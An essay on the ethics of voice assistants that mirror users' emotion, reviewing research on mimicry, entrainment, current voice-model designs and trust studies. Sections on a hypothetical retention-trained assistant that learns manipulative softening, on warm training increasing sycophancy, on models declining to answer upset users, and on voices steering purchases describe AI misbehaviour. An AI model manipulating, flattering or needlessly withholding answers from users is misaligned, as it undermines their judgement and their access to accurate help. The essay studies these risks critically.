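# The ethics of voice assistants that mirror a user's emotion: persuasion, manipulation and consent

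## Mirroring, rapport and the question of manipulation

Some voice assistants now mirror their users, adjusting their tone, pace, wording or apparent emotion to resemble the user's. A hurried user gets a brisk answer, and a subdued one gets a slower, softer reply. People do much the same to each other, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have long linked the habit to liking and trust. That link makes mirroring attractive to companies but also ethically awkward. Mirroring might help users, but because it wins trust without giving them a reason for it, it might also bypass their judgement.

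Mirroring can be as modest as matching how chatty a user is. For *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019), Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues at Apple wrote one weather forecast at five levels of chattiness, hardly changing the forecast itself. The shortest version was "74 and clear." The longest began "Well, my sources are telling me" and went on to advise against bothering with a sweater. An experimenter behind a screen scored how chatty each spoken request was, and the assistant replied at the same level.

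When two people talk, each usually adjusts to the other, and they become more alike in how they speak. Linguists call this entrainment. *LEEETs-Dial* (2023) gives the example of "reservation" and "booking", where one speaker adopts the other's word. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) adds that sentence structure, speech rate and intonation can converge too, and cites evidence that people also shift their pitch, loudness and speed towards artificial voices. A user may therefore begin to speak more like an assistant that never adapts to them. In the opposite process, disentrainment, speakers become less alike, as when one person in a quarrel gets louder and the other goes quiet.

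Much mirroring happens in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech. "Fine" said quickly on a rising note is consent, but the same word said low and flat after a pause usually isn't. Rapport is the feeling of being in tune with a conversation partner, usually with liking and trust. *Speech Entrainment in Multi-Party Conversations with a Digital Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which closer entrainment, or matching between speakers, was correlated with more effective communication and with social desirability. This correlation doesn't establish whether matching causes liking or results from it.

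### The chameleon effect

*The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) tested by experiment whether mirroring causes rapport or results from it. The title refers to the unconscious copying of other people's postures, mannerisms and facial expressions.

In the first experiment, each student took turns describing magazine photographs with one partner and then with another. Both partners were confederates, who worked for the experimenters but posed as participants. One rubbed their face throughout and the other shook a foot, and only one of them smiled. Judges who could not see the confederates then watched videos of 35 students and counted how often they smiled, rubbed their faces and shook their feet. The students smiled about once a minute with the smiling partner and about a third as often with the other. They rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with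 the foot-shaker, though the difference in foot-shaking, on its own, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the experimenter questioned the students afterwards, none mentioned the rubbing or the shaking.

The second experiment reversed the roles, with the confederate either copying the student's posture and movements or sitting in a relaxed, neutral position. Seventy-two students then rated her on a nine-point scale. On average, those she had copied rated her as more likable (6.62, against 5.91 in the neutral group) and the conversation as smoother (6.76 against 6.02).

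Chartrand and Bargh explain the copying by a link between perception and behaviour, in which seeing an action makes a person more likely to perform it, even without intending to. They also offer a plausible account, which the experiments did not test directly, of why being copied increases liking. They suggest that people want to belong, that similarity makes an encounter easier, and that copying signals similarity. On this account, the person copied feels more at ease without looking for the reason. It probably matters that the copying usually goes unnoticed, because someone who noticed it would have reason to wonder what the other person wanted.

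The second experiment is more relevant to the ethics of designed products. The confederate copied the students on instruction, under a cover story, and they still liked her better. The effect of mimicry on liking therefore does not seem to depend on the mimic's sincerity.

The evidence for this well-known effect is also mixed. Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues (2025), in *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation*, describe replications as inconsistent and the effects as small. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, had animated figures copy people's head and torso movements after a short delay. In their first study, they found a weak gain in rapport. In the second, whose analysis they had preregistered, they found none, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. *Does it pay to imitate?* (2021)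 reports no evidence of social gains from copying a partner's words.

In Wicher and colleagues' own experiment, participants chose between paintings while a confederate either copied their pointing gesture or picked the same picture. Copying the gesture increased liking only slightly, while copying the choice produced a strong sense of affiliation on several measures. If that carries over to machines, an assistant may win more goodwill by going along with users' preferences than by sounding like them.

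### Social habits and talking machines

All of this concerns people, or figures that look like people, but a text-only program first made it clear that a machine could draw similar responses. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program, which was written at MIT and held typed conversations by following rules. It scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence into parts around it, and reassembled the parts with a stock phrase. Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you".

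The best-known set of rules for Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can plausibly appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption, which comes from the speaker rather than the program, helps the speaker keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

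Weizenbaum had not expected users to respond so strongly to his program, ELIZA. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story about his secretary is an anecdote, and the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) warns that writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the published transcript. Archive drafts indicate that someone tidied that transcript before publication.

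Better evidence came from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people apply a rule of manners to computers. People evaluate someone more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when a third party does. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated it on the same machine, on an identical machine elsewhere, or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine rated it more favourably. A second study of thirty people using voice-based computers had the same result. The participants were experienced computer users and denied having been polite.

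This line of research became known as "computers are social actors". As summarised in *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2021), people apply social rules to computers while fully aware that they are dealing with machines. The paper's own survey of 500 voice-assistant users found that those with a more developed relationship to the device also trusted it more and saw more human traits in it, though a survey cannot show which came first.

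Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to please or appease a "human" interviewer than a computer one, so findings about human rapport may not all apply as strongly to machines. But the politeness studies give reason to doubt that users will be unmoved by a voice just because they know it is artificial.

### Recognising, matching, sympathising, agreeing

In the published transcript, a user types that she is depressed, and ELIZA replies, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The program had found a word and attached a phrase to it, so it expressed sympathy without recognising a feeling. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) treats ELIZA as an early example of mirroring and contrasts it with present chatbots, which he says can recognise a user's emotional state and mimic it. Discussions of "empathetic" machines often treat several such abilities as one.

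Suppose a man tells a voice assistant, loudly and fast, that his landlord is a crook. Software that recognises emotion assigns a label such as "angry", and he may never hear any result of it. An assistant that matches his emotion speaks louder and faster too. An assistant can express sympathy by saying calmly that the situation sounds maddening. A calm voice is often kinder to an angry speaker, so sympathy and matching can call for opposite tones. An assistant that agrees with him says that the landlord is a crook, which may be false.

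Recognising a user's emotion, matching it, expressing sympathy and agreeing with the user raise different ethical problems. Recognition raises privacy questions even when the assistant's voice never changes. Matching may influence a user who is unaware of it. An expression of sympathy raises the question of whether anything feels that sympathy, and agreement can mislead. An assistant can also do one of these without the others. For example, it can copy a speaker's pace without identifying the speaker's mood.

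### Kinds of influence

Persuasion here means influencing a person by giving them reasons or evidence to weigh, such as truthfully telling a customer that a cheaper plan exists. Coercion uses force or threats and leaves the person no acceptable alternative. Deception means causing or exploiting a false belief. Exploitation matters for voice assistants because a company can profit from a caller's mistaken belief that a human is listening, even if it never said so.

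Manipulation is harder to define. It is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and most people think it is usually wrong. Krook notes that its exact meaning is contested and varies between medicine, politics and law, though he thinks it involves deception or trickery in all three. A guilt trip may be a counterexample, since it can manipulate someone using only true statements.

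### The cancellation call

In an invented case, a woman phones a streaming service at half past nine in the evening to cancel her subscription. She has worked a double shift and has found a second $15 charge on her card this month. An AI voice answers and says that it is an automated assistant, but not that it adapts to callers. She speaks slowly in a low voice, which catches when she mentions the charge. The software registers signs of tiredness and distress, and the assistant lowers its pitch, slows down and leaves longer pauses. It repeats her own words back to her: "You were charged again, and you want to cancel."

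*The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 46 customers who brought complaints to the service desk of a large grocery shop. The clerk repeated the complaint in the customer's own words to half of them, and said only "yes", "clear" or "done" to the rest. Customers who heard their words repeated rated the clerk higher on a seven-point scale (6.41 against 5.61). They also gave higher ratings for their opinion of the shop and their willingness to return (6.20 against 5.33). But repeating a complaint also shows that the clerk has understood it, which saying "done" does not, so the customers may have been responding to the imitation or to the evidence of understanding. The same uncertainty applies when a voice assistant repeats a user's words, and it is a reason to ask what the company wanted the repetition to achieve.

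The call has four versions, which sound identical up to this point but differ in the purpose of the mirroring and in what happens next.

In the clarity version, the company wants callers to understand what they hear. Its designers found that tired people miss steps when a voice speaks faster than they can follow, and that callers who say "cancel" understand "cancel" but may be confused by "end your membership". They judge the system by how often callers ask it to repeat something. The assistant explains the duplicate charge, asks the caller to confirm, and cancels.

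The comfort version of the assistant tries to make the caller feel better. It keeps its voice low and adds that this sounds like a miserable end to a long day. The designers count the call a success if she sounds less upset at the end than at the start. She gets her cancellation in this version too, perhaps a minute later than necessary.

In the sales version, the designers chose mirroring because their trials showed that mirrored callers cancel less, and the company tracks only the share of callers who stay. The assistant lets the caller talk and matches her pace. When she starts to sound calmer, it offers three months at half price in the same gentle tone. The offer is real and every statement is true. If she asks a second time to cancel, the assistant does it.

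In the learned version, the company trained its assistant on many past calls, rewarding those that ended with the subscription still running. Slowing down and softening its voice for tired callers happened to make that outcome more likely, so the assistant did it more often. The caller hears the same half-price offer at the same moment as in the sales version, but nobody chose the mirroring or wrote an instruction for it, and no company document mentions it. An engineer asked why the voice had softened could answer only by studying the trained system.

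## How a voice assistant detects and matches a user's tone

In the cancellation call, the assistant arrives at its softer reply in four steps. The software takes in the caller's voice, estimates her emotional state, chooses a style for the reply and produces speech in that style. Older systems use separate programs for these steps. Newer ones combine most of them inside one trained model, but the sequence is still a useful guide to what they do.

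A microphone turns the voice into a stream of numbers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies 16,000 numbers a second for the company's voice service. Software can use short slices of that stream to calculate pitch (the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz), loudness, speaking speed, the length of pauses, and jitter (the small irregularity from one vibration to the next).

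The second step estimates the speaker's emotion from these measurements. Some programs output a label with a confidence level, such as "sad, 70%". Others rate the speaker on scales, for example from calm to agitated and from unpleasant to pleasant. The measurements alone are often ambiguous, since a tired voice and a sad one can both be low, slow and quiet.

Mirroring is only one option at the third step. *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested which style people choose by putting them in the assistant's role. Sixty participants listened to an emoji describe five situations, including a betrayal by a close friend and the discovery of a body in dark woods, and had 20 seconds to answer each one. After the angry, sad and frightened clips, most replied in a neutral tone, so people who want to help someone upset may not mirror them at all. This evidence is weak,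 however, because the instructions invited participants to comfort the emoji, and the researchers classified the replies with an emotion-recognition program whose errors would affect the result.

At the last step, a speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound at the chosen pitch, speed and loudness.

### A simple matching rule

A designer can write the third step as a formula:

output = baseline + a × (the user's deviation from their own normal, in standard deviations) × (the assistant's standard deviation)

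The standard deviation measures how far a voice's pitch typically varies from its average. Suppose a man usually speaks at 120 Hz with a standard deviation of 10 Hz, and today he speaks at 135 Hz, which is 1.5 standard deviations above his average. The assistant has a baseline of 200 Hz and a standard deviation of 20 Hz. If a, the fraction of his deviation that the assistant copies, is 0.5, its pitch becomes 200 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 215 Hz. If a is 0, its pitch stays at 200 Hz. If a is 1, its pitch rises to 230 Hz, which is also 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline. Measuring in standard deviations lets a high voice follow the changes in a low one without copying its pitch.

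When a is negative, the assistant's voice moves away from the user's. At −0.5, the assistant would reply to the same man at 185 Hz. This deliberate disentrainment may suit a user who is shouting. Each feature can have its own a, so an assistant could slow down with a slow speaker but stay quiet with a loud one.

The formula measures deviation from the user's normal voice, but for a first-time caller the company has only an average for other people. If that average is 200 Hz, with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, a woman who always speaks at 170 Hz gets a deviation of −1.5. With *a* set to 0.5, the assistant drops to 185 Hz, as if she were subdued, even though she is in her ordinary mood. The company could fix this by storing a profile of her voice, but she may not want it to keep one.

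The formula doesn't show why designers chose a particular value for a. In the cancellation call, the designers of the clarity version might choose 0.5 after counting requests to repeat something, while the designers of the sales version might choose the same value after counting cancellations. But an auditor could at least find the number and ask for the tests used to choose it.

### Three architectures

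How much emotional information reaches the assistant depends on its design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of design. The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models: one transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received only the transcript, so its input was the same for a cheerful "fine" and a flat one. Two OpenAI engineers write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) that such chains were slow and ignored tone and pacing.

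A chain keeps the user's wording, so it can still copy vocabulary or respond to "I'm exhausted". A developer can also add a program that labels the emotion in the audio and passes the label along with the transcript. The label recovers, in a word or two, part of what the transcript lost. This setup also leaves a record that people can read later of what the user said, how the software labelled their emotion and what voice settings it chose.

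The second design, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, has a single model that takes in and produces audio. According to Uberti and Malkani, this preserved details that transcription lost. A catch in the user's voice can affect the words and the sound of the reply. But the model still takes turns, and a small separate program, the turn detector, uses silence to judge when the user has finished. Distressed people often hesitate, and the detector can mistake a hesitation for the end of a turn. The model also gives no sign that it is listening until the user stops.

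A full-duplex model, the third design, can listen and speak at the same time and needs no separate turn detector. OpenAI says that GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. When a person makes these sounds, which linguists call backchannels, they signal attention and, depending on the tone, sympathy or agreement. A full-duplex model can use a speaker's pauses, overlaps and changes of pace as cues mid-sentence, and it has many more chances to react to them. A caller who talks for half a minute gets one reply from a turn-taking model, but might get three or four murmurs and a reply from a full-duplex one.

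The transcript of such a conversation can be incomplete. ChatGPT's display and parts of its safety and analytics systems still work with separate messages, so a server has to divide the continuous speech into turns. Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant does not necessarily become a separate message. Anyone who checks a call by reading the transcript could therefore miss the murmurs as well as the tone. GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a text model in the background. The engineers describe building messages from partial transcripts and timing signals and do not mention tone, so the background model may work from words alone, like the language model in a chain, although OpenAI does not say so.

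In a chain, the matching rule can be a line of code that shows the coefficient a. An end-to-end model, trained as a whole to turn incoming sound into outgoing sound, may have no such line. People adjust their speech to match each other, so a model trained on recorded conversations may learn to do the same. To find out, a tester would have to play it the same sentence at several pitches and measure the replies. If the assistant's pitch has a standard deviation of 20 Hz and rises by 10 Hz for each standard deviation that the user's pitch rises, the assistant behaves as if a were 0.5. The matching is also harder to switch off. A developer can instruct the model to keep an even tone, but would have to measure the replies again to learn whether the instruction worked, and for which speakers.

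### What the makers state

Of the three makers considered here, Google describes mirroring most directly. Google Cloud lists a feature called affective dialog, which "adapts response style and tone to match the user's input expression". Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes the model more loosely, as one that "attempts to understand and respond based on" the user's tone and emotional expressions, which would also cover staying calm with an angry caller.

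Developers turn on affective dialog in gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio, the older of Google's two current conversational models, by setting "enable_affective_dialog" to true. Google Cloud says this setting does not apply to the newer gemini-3.8-live, yet the overview lists affective dialog among that model's features. Google has probably built it in without a switch, but that is an inference from the two pages. Even with the older model, the developer controls the setting and callers would not see it. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, an intermediate model, recognised pitch and pace better than the 2.5 model, but this claim is about recognising tone, not matching it.

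When OpenAI launched GPT-Live on July 8, 2026, it emphasised smoother conversation and better listening. It does not say that the model matches a user's emotion. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the model can follow pauses, interruptions and changes in pace when determining whether to respond. This means the model adapts its timing to the user. The design would also allow its pitch or apparent feeling to follow the user's, but measurements would be needed to establish whether they do.

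Developers who build on GPT-Live can ask the model to mirror users. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced in September that developers could shape an agent's tone, pace and style through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for a model. It lists customer support by phone among the uses. A company could therefore write "match the caller's energy", or the reverse, in a prompt that callers do not see.

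The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers on November 19. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove the older Advanced and Standard voices from ChatGPT's settings on December 11 and move the people who chose them to Live. Advanced voice will remain for video and screen sharing for now. Users who find the murmuring intrusive will still be able to ask the model to stay quiet and listen, but they will no longer be able to select an older voice that cannot murmur.

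Nuance Labs, a Seattle company, released Emma, a full-duplex character with a voice and a moving face, on November 9, 2026. Both are based on the actress Courtney Goffney, whom Skinner (2026) interviewed for *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. The company mainly measured timing. For *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026), it took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations and compared when its model began to answer with when the original person had. The two sets of timings overlapped by 89%, against 35% for the next closest system. The figures for GPT-Live and Gemini Live include network delay, which puts them at some disadvantage.

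A voice assistant can time its replies as a person would without copying the particular user. Nuance Labs says it designed Emma's emotions and mannerisms to fit one specific character, with "one face, one voice, one temperament", and that Emma will disagree with people. If that description is accurate, Emma is lifelike without doing much emotional mirroring. Making a voice realistic and making it mirror the user are separate design choices, though a product may do both.

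### How well software recognises emotion

Google and OpenAI give no figure in their descriptions of these products for how often the models judge a speaker's emotion correctly. A single figure would be hard to interpret. Researchers usually score a program by its agreement with labels from human listeners, who often disagree with each other. Programs also tend to do better on actors performing a few distinct emotions than on everyday speech, where feelings are milder and mixed. A high score on acted anger is therefore weak evidence that a program can judge the emotion of a tired caller on a poor phone line.

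Ma and colleagues note that recognition can fail with accents, dialects and background noise, and that cultures differ in how people express anger or sadness. A program trained mostly on one group of speakers may mistake another group's ordinary intonation for a sign of feeling. In their own measurements, loudness, jitter and the rate at which the sound wave crosses zero differed between only some sets of replies. The paper describes differences only between replies to the happy clip and replies to another clip, and none between replies to the angry clip and replies to the sad one.

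Even a fairly accurate program can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 callers are distressed, and a program detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 distressed callers and 95 others, so about seven in ten of the callers it flags are not distressed. In the comfort version of the cancellation call, those 95 people get sympathy they don't need. If the program's errors mostly involve speakers with one accent, that group gets most of the misplaced sympathy.

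A voice assistant that recognizes emotion poorly may still mirror it effectively. The matching rule doesn't need an estimate of emotion, and an end-to-end model may respond to a feeling without producing a label that someone could check.

### Mirroring that nobody asked for

In the learned version of the cancellation call, even a very small difference in retention could produce the mirroring. Suppose that 55% of tired callers stay after an ordinary reply and 58% after a softened one. No one could notice that three-point gap in a single call, but over a hundred thousand calls it would steadily push the assistant towards softening its replies. The reward is the same whether the caller wanted the half-price offer or found it awkward to refuse a kind voice.

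User ratings can have a similar effect, because people may rate a call as pleasant without knowing what made it so. OpenAI asked people to compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode after matched conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. OpenAI presents these comparisons as evaluations, not training, but a company that chooses between candidate models this way favours whatever its evaluators enjoy, which might include mirroring. Neither Google nor OpenAI says in its descriptions of these products that it trains voice models on retention, so mirroring learned this way remains hypothetical.

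There is better evidence that ratings reward agreement in text. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that matching a user's stated view often earns higher ratings, and that optimising for those ratings can make a model less truthful. Nuance Labs likewise blames preference data for assistants that are "agreeable to a fault". This fits Wicher and colleagues' finding that copying someone's choice won far more goodwill than copying their gesture. If agreement pleases people more than a matching tone does, training on ratings may push an assistant towards agreement even when its designers only wanted it to sound friendly.

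### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether changing a model's manner also changes what it tells people. Sycophancy here means affirming a user's incorrect beliefs. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts. They trained five language models on these conversations, then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

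The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the overall average.

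To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

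Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They argue that training on chat logs can lower a model's scores on factual tests, whatever their tone, because the logs are so unlike the tests. They added a control that the earlier experiment lacked, training models on chat logs with unaltered replies from the same public collection. A version of Llama, Meta's open model, lost 9 points on a test of common misconceptions after this neutral training and also lost 9 after warm training. On school mathematics, it lost 14 points after neutral training and gained 2 after warm training.

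This objection is serious but not decisive. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the cold control was run on larger models, which showed little damage. Small models may be easier to disrupt. But a cold rewrite is not neutral, and practice in being direct might improve accuracy. A neutral control on large models would help decide between the two explanations.

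The newer paper's sycophancy test also had little room to detect harm, because its three models resisted the user's view in only about 4 to 6% of cases before any extra training. The paper also tested honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. When Shi and colleagues used data closer to the tests, training on uniformly warm replies lowered all three models' honesty scores, Llama's from 50% to 27%. Every model scored higher when the training varied the tone by subject than with uniform warmth. That training also included firm replies to users who were wrong, so tone may not account for the whole difference.

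The two papers' findings on emotional users also differ. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, honesty scores rose in all six models and sycophancy fell slightly, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. A model can therefore give an upset user a worse answer by being too cautious as well as by being too agreeable.

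Both papers studied text, and their warm models were warm to everyone, so neither shows that a voice assistant that lowers its pitch for a tired caller will also give her more false information. They do give developers a reason to test tone and accuracy together, with users who sound upset and are wrong about something. Shi and colleagues also found that instructions can limit the loss of accuracy in at least one model. GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62% when it was told to be warm throughout. Of all the instructions they tried, telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the best trivia score.

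## Effects of matching on trust and choices in a single conversation

How much mirroring matters ethically depends partly on how much it changes what people think and do. In a single phone call, an assistant that softens its voice for a tired customer might win her trust or change her decision, or it might just sound pleasant. Researchers have tested parts of this for about twenty years, but they have matched very different things, including how talkative users are, the pitch and loudness of their sentences, the general sound of their voices and their moods. A result for one of these may not hold for the others. Most studies from before 2025 also used synthetic voices far less lifelike than today's.

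### Talkativeness

Metcalf and colleagues reported that mirroring raised trust in their 2019 experiment at Apple. The 20 participants, 17 of them men, first filled in a survey about digital assistants that included questions about trust. Each then used an assistant that was always chatty and one that was always brief, in random order, followed by one that matched the chattiness of each request on a five-point scale. A hidden experimenter operated all three. The mean trust rating rose from 4.0 out of 7, the neutral point of the scale, to 4.46 in a survey at the end of the session.

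The rise was statistically significant, but mirroring is only one of its possible causes. Participants rated their trust before and after the whole session, so the gain may have come from the chatty assistant, the brief one, or getting used to the set-up. Mirroring always came last, and no comparison group spent the same time with an assistant that did not mirror. The hidden operator probably also misheard less often than the commercial assistants of 2019, which participants likely had in mind when they answered the first survey. The task with the mirroring assistant, planning an imaginary evening out from a series of drawings, may also have been more fun than following short written prompts with the other two.

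Even a better-designed version of the study would measure the effects of matching talkativeness rather than emotion. Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred the chatty assistant to the brief one, although only 12 were classed as chatty themselves. The style of the reply made a significant difference for directions, weather and web searches, but not for timers or factual questions. An angry user and a happy one can both ask for the weather in three words, and the Apple assistant would have given both the same short reply, such as "74 and clear."

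### Pitch, loudness and speed

In *An empirical study of the effect of acoustic-prosodic entrainment*, Gálvez, Gravano and colleagues (2020) measured trust by what people did, because people can say they trust a machine without acting on it. They had 98 native speakers of Argentine Spanish play the card game Go Fish against a computer in a Buenos Aires laboratory between 2015 and 2017. On each turn, the player had to ask one of two animated helpers, Amanda or Eugenia, which card to request, and had to follow the advice. The experimenters paid players partly by their score and told them that one helper ran on a smarter algorithm. Both helpers actually used the same algorithm, which kept the quality of their advice about equal.

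The helpers differed in how their voices responded to the player. The rule resembles the matching formula in the previous section but uses percentages instead of standard deviations. If a player asked for advice 20% faster than their own average, a matching helper answered 20% faster than its normal speed, a disentraining helper answered 20% slower, and a static helper did not change. Some players chose between a matching helper and a disentraining one, and others between a matching helper and a static one. Each of the experiment's four rounds had different players and varied different features. The table gives the share of turns on which players chose the helper in the left-hand column.

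| What the helper did | Chosen over a helper doing the opposite | Chosen over a static helper |
|---|---|---|
| Matched speed | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Matched speed, pitch and loudness | 57.1% | 47.7% |
| Matched pitch and loudness | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| Matched pitch and loudness, moved away from speed | 47.3% | 45.9% |

Only two of the eight figures, 43.0% and 57.1%, differ significantly from an even split. In the first case, players favoured a helper with a steady voice over one that matched their speed. In the second, they favoured a helper that matched all three features over one whose voice moved away from theirs on all three.

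The finding that matching loudness raised trust and matching pitch lowered it comes from a turn-by-turn analysis. A helper that follows the player's loudness hardly changes its voice if the player speaks evenly, so Gálvez and colleagues calculated how much the helper's voice changed on each turn and checked whether the player chose the same helper on the next. They pooled the 45 players who had a static helper as the alternative and whose games met their criteria. When exposure to loudness matching rose by one standard deviation, the chance of keeping the helper rose by about 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in exposure to pitch matching lowered it by about 2.8 percentage points. For comparison, advice that sent the player to "Go Fish", which reduced their score, lowered it by about 16 percentage points.

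Neither effect is secure. The pitch effect misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The loudness effect appeared in two rounds but not in the last, when the helper also moved away from the player's speaking speed. Gálvez and colleagues excluded a third of the games because the player had switched helpers very rarely or almost every turn, though they report that looser exclusion rules gave similar results.

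The card game also measured only one kind of trust. Players judged whether a helper was competent, and had no reason to wonder whether it was acting in their interest. The woman in the cancellation call probably believes the assistant can cancel a subscription, but she may well doubt that it is meant to help her do so.

Beňuš, Trnka and colleagues (2018) found that some users preferred advice from a voice that moved away from their own (*Prosodic entrainment and trust in human-computer interaction*). Their 32 Slovak speakers played an adventure game in which two owls gave conflicting advice at up to 37 decisions. One owl's pitch, loudness and speed followed the player's, and the other's did the reverse. The game never showed whether the advice had been good. Overall, players more often followed the owl whose voice moved away from theirs. This preference came mostly from the 18 women, and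 the 14 men had no strong preference.

The women tended to say they liked the disentraining owl more and that it gave better advice. When asked whose voice they liked more, they had no preference, although the experimenters had varied only the voices. They may have responded to a difference they could not identify.

This result is weak support for a theory. The players' voices varied so little that the two owls sounded almost the same in pilot tests, so the experimenters exaggerated the shifts, turning a change of 1 to 3% in the player's voice into a change of 7% in the owl's. The women may have disliked exaggerated matching that they would have accepted in a subtler form. The experiment also had no static owl, so it can't separate a dislike of matching from a liking for contrast. At the last and most dangerous decision, 14 of the 24 players who got that far followed the matching owl, a split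 that could easily be due to chance.

Close matching can also give offence. Gálvez and colleagues cite work by Giles from 1979, in which listeners found a speaker patronising when he or she matched their pronunciation, speed and content all at once. Speaking differently from the user can be useful, too. They describe a dialogue system built by Fandrianto and Eskenazi in 2012 that lowered its volume when users shouted, and the users then tended to shout less. These experiments give little support to the assumption that more matching always means more trust.

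### Movements and moods

An influential early claim that a mimicking machine can change someone's opinion came from a 2005 virtual reality experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee. An animated figure argued for a campus security rule while either repeating the listener's own head movements four seconds later or replaying those of a previous listener. People found the mimicking figure, which Bailenson and Yee called a "digital chameleon", more persuasive and rated it more favourably, mostly without noticing the mimicry.

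The replay was a good control because both figures moved like a real person, but only one copied the person watching. Later attempts to get social benefits from virtual mimicry, however, have had poor results. In a preregistered study, Hale and Hamilton also used figures that copied head movements and found no gain in rapport. Their study did not exactly repeat the 2005 experiment, so it doesn't refute the result about persuasion. But it makes that result risky to rely on, and even riskier to extend from head movements to voices.

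Clifford Nass led a 2005 study in which happy and sad drivers used a car navigation system that spoke in a happy or a sad voice. According to the summary in *Prosodic alignment toward emotionally expressive speech* (Cohn, Predeck and colleagues, 2021), drivers had fewer accidents, paid more attention, talked more and liked the system better when the voice matched their mood.

This is the most encouraging of the older results because the driver benefited. But Cohn and colleagues point out that the study had no neutral voice. A cheerful voice may irritate a sad driver, and the irritation may cause the accidents. If so, the benefit comes from avoiding a clash of moods, and an even, unemotional voice might do that equally well for every driver without detecting anyone's feelings.

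Emotion can also pass from the machine to the user. Cohn and colleagues asked 66 students to repeat words such as "awesome" after hearing them from a woman and from Amazon's Alexa. The students drew the words out more and spoke at a higher, more varied pitch when the words they heard were expressive rather than flat. The pattern was similar for both voices. An assistant that matches a user's mood might therefore pass some of that mood back to the user. But the analysis covered only cheerful words, so it provides no evidence that a subdued assistant makes a tired caller more subdued.

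### Choices in a mock shop

Trust matters ethically mainly because people act on it. The largest reported effect of a voice on choices comes from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In a preliminary study, 24 people checked that a set of synthetic Mandarin voices sounded as intended. In the main experiment, 36 people used a mock shopping site and a question-answering site while a female voice recommended products, urged them to buy or vouched for information. The voice was either neutral or in one of five styles (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain), each with a normal and an exaggerated form.

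The paper's abstract reports changes in behaviour of "up to +2027.6%". This is the increase in how often participants picked the particular product that the voice was promoting. They picked it 2.9% of the time with the neutral voice, 35.3% with the authoritative voice, which was slow and low, and 61.7% with the exaggerated authoritative voice. The increase from 2.9% to 61.7% is 58.8 percentage points, which is 2,027.6% of the original 2.9%.

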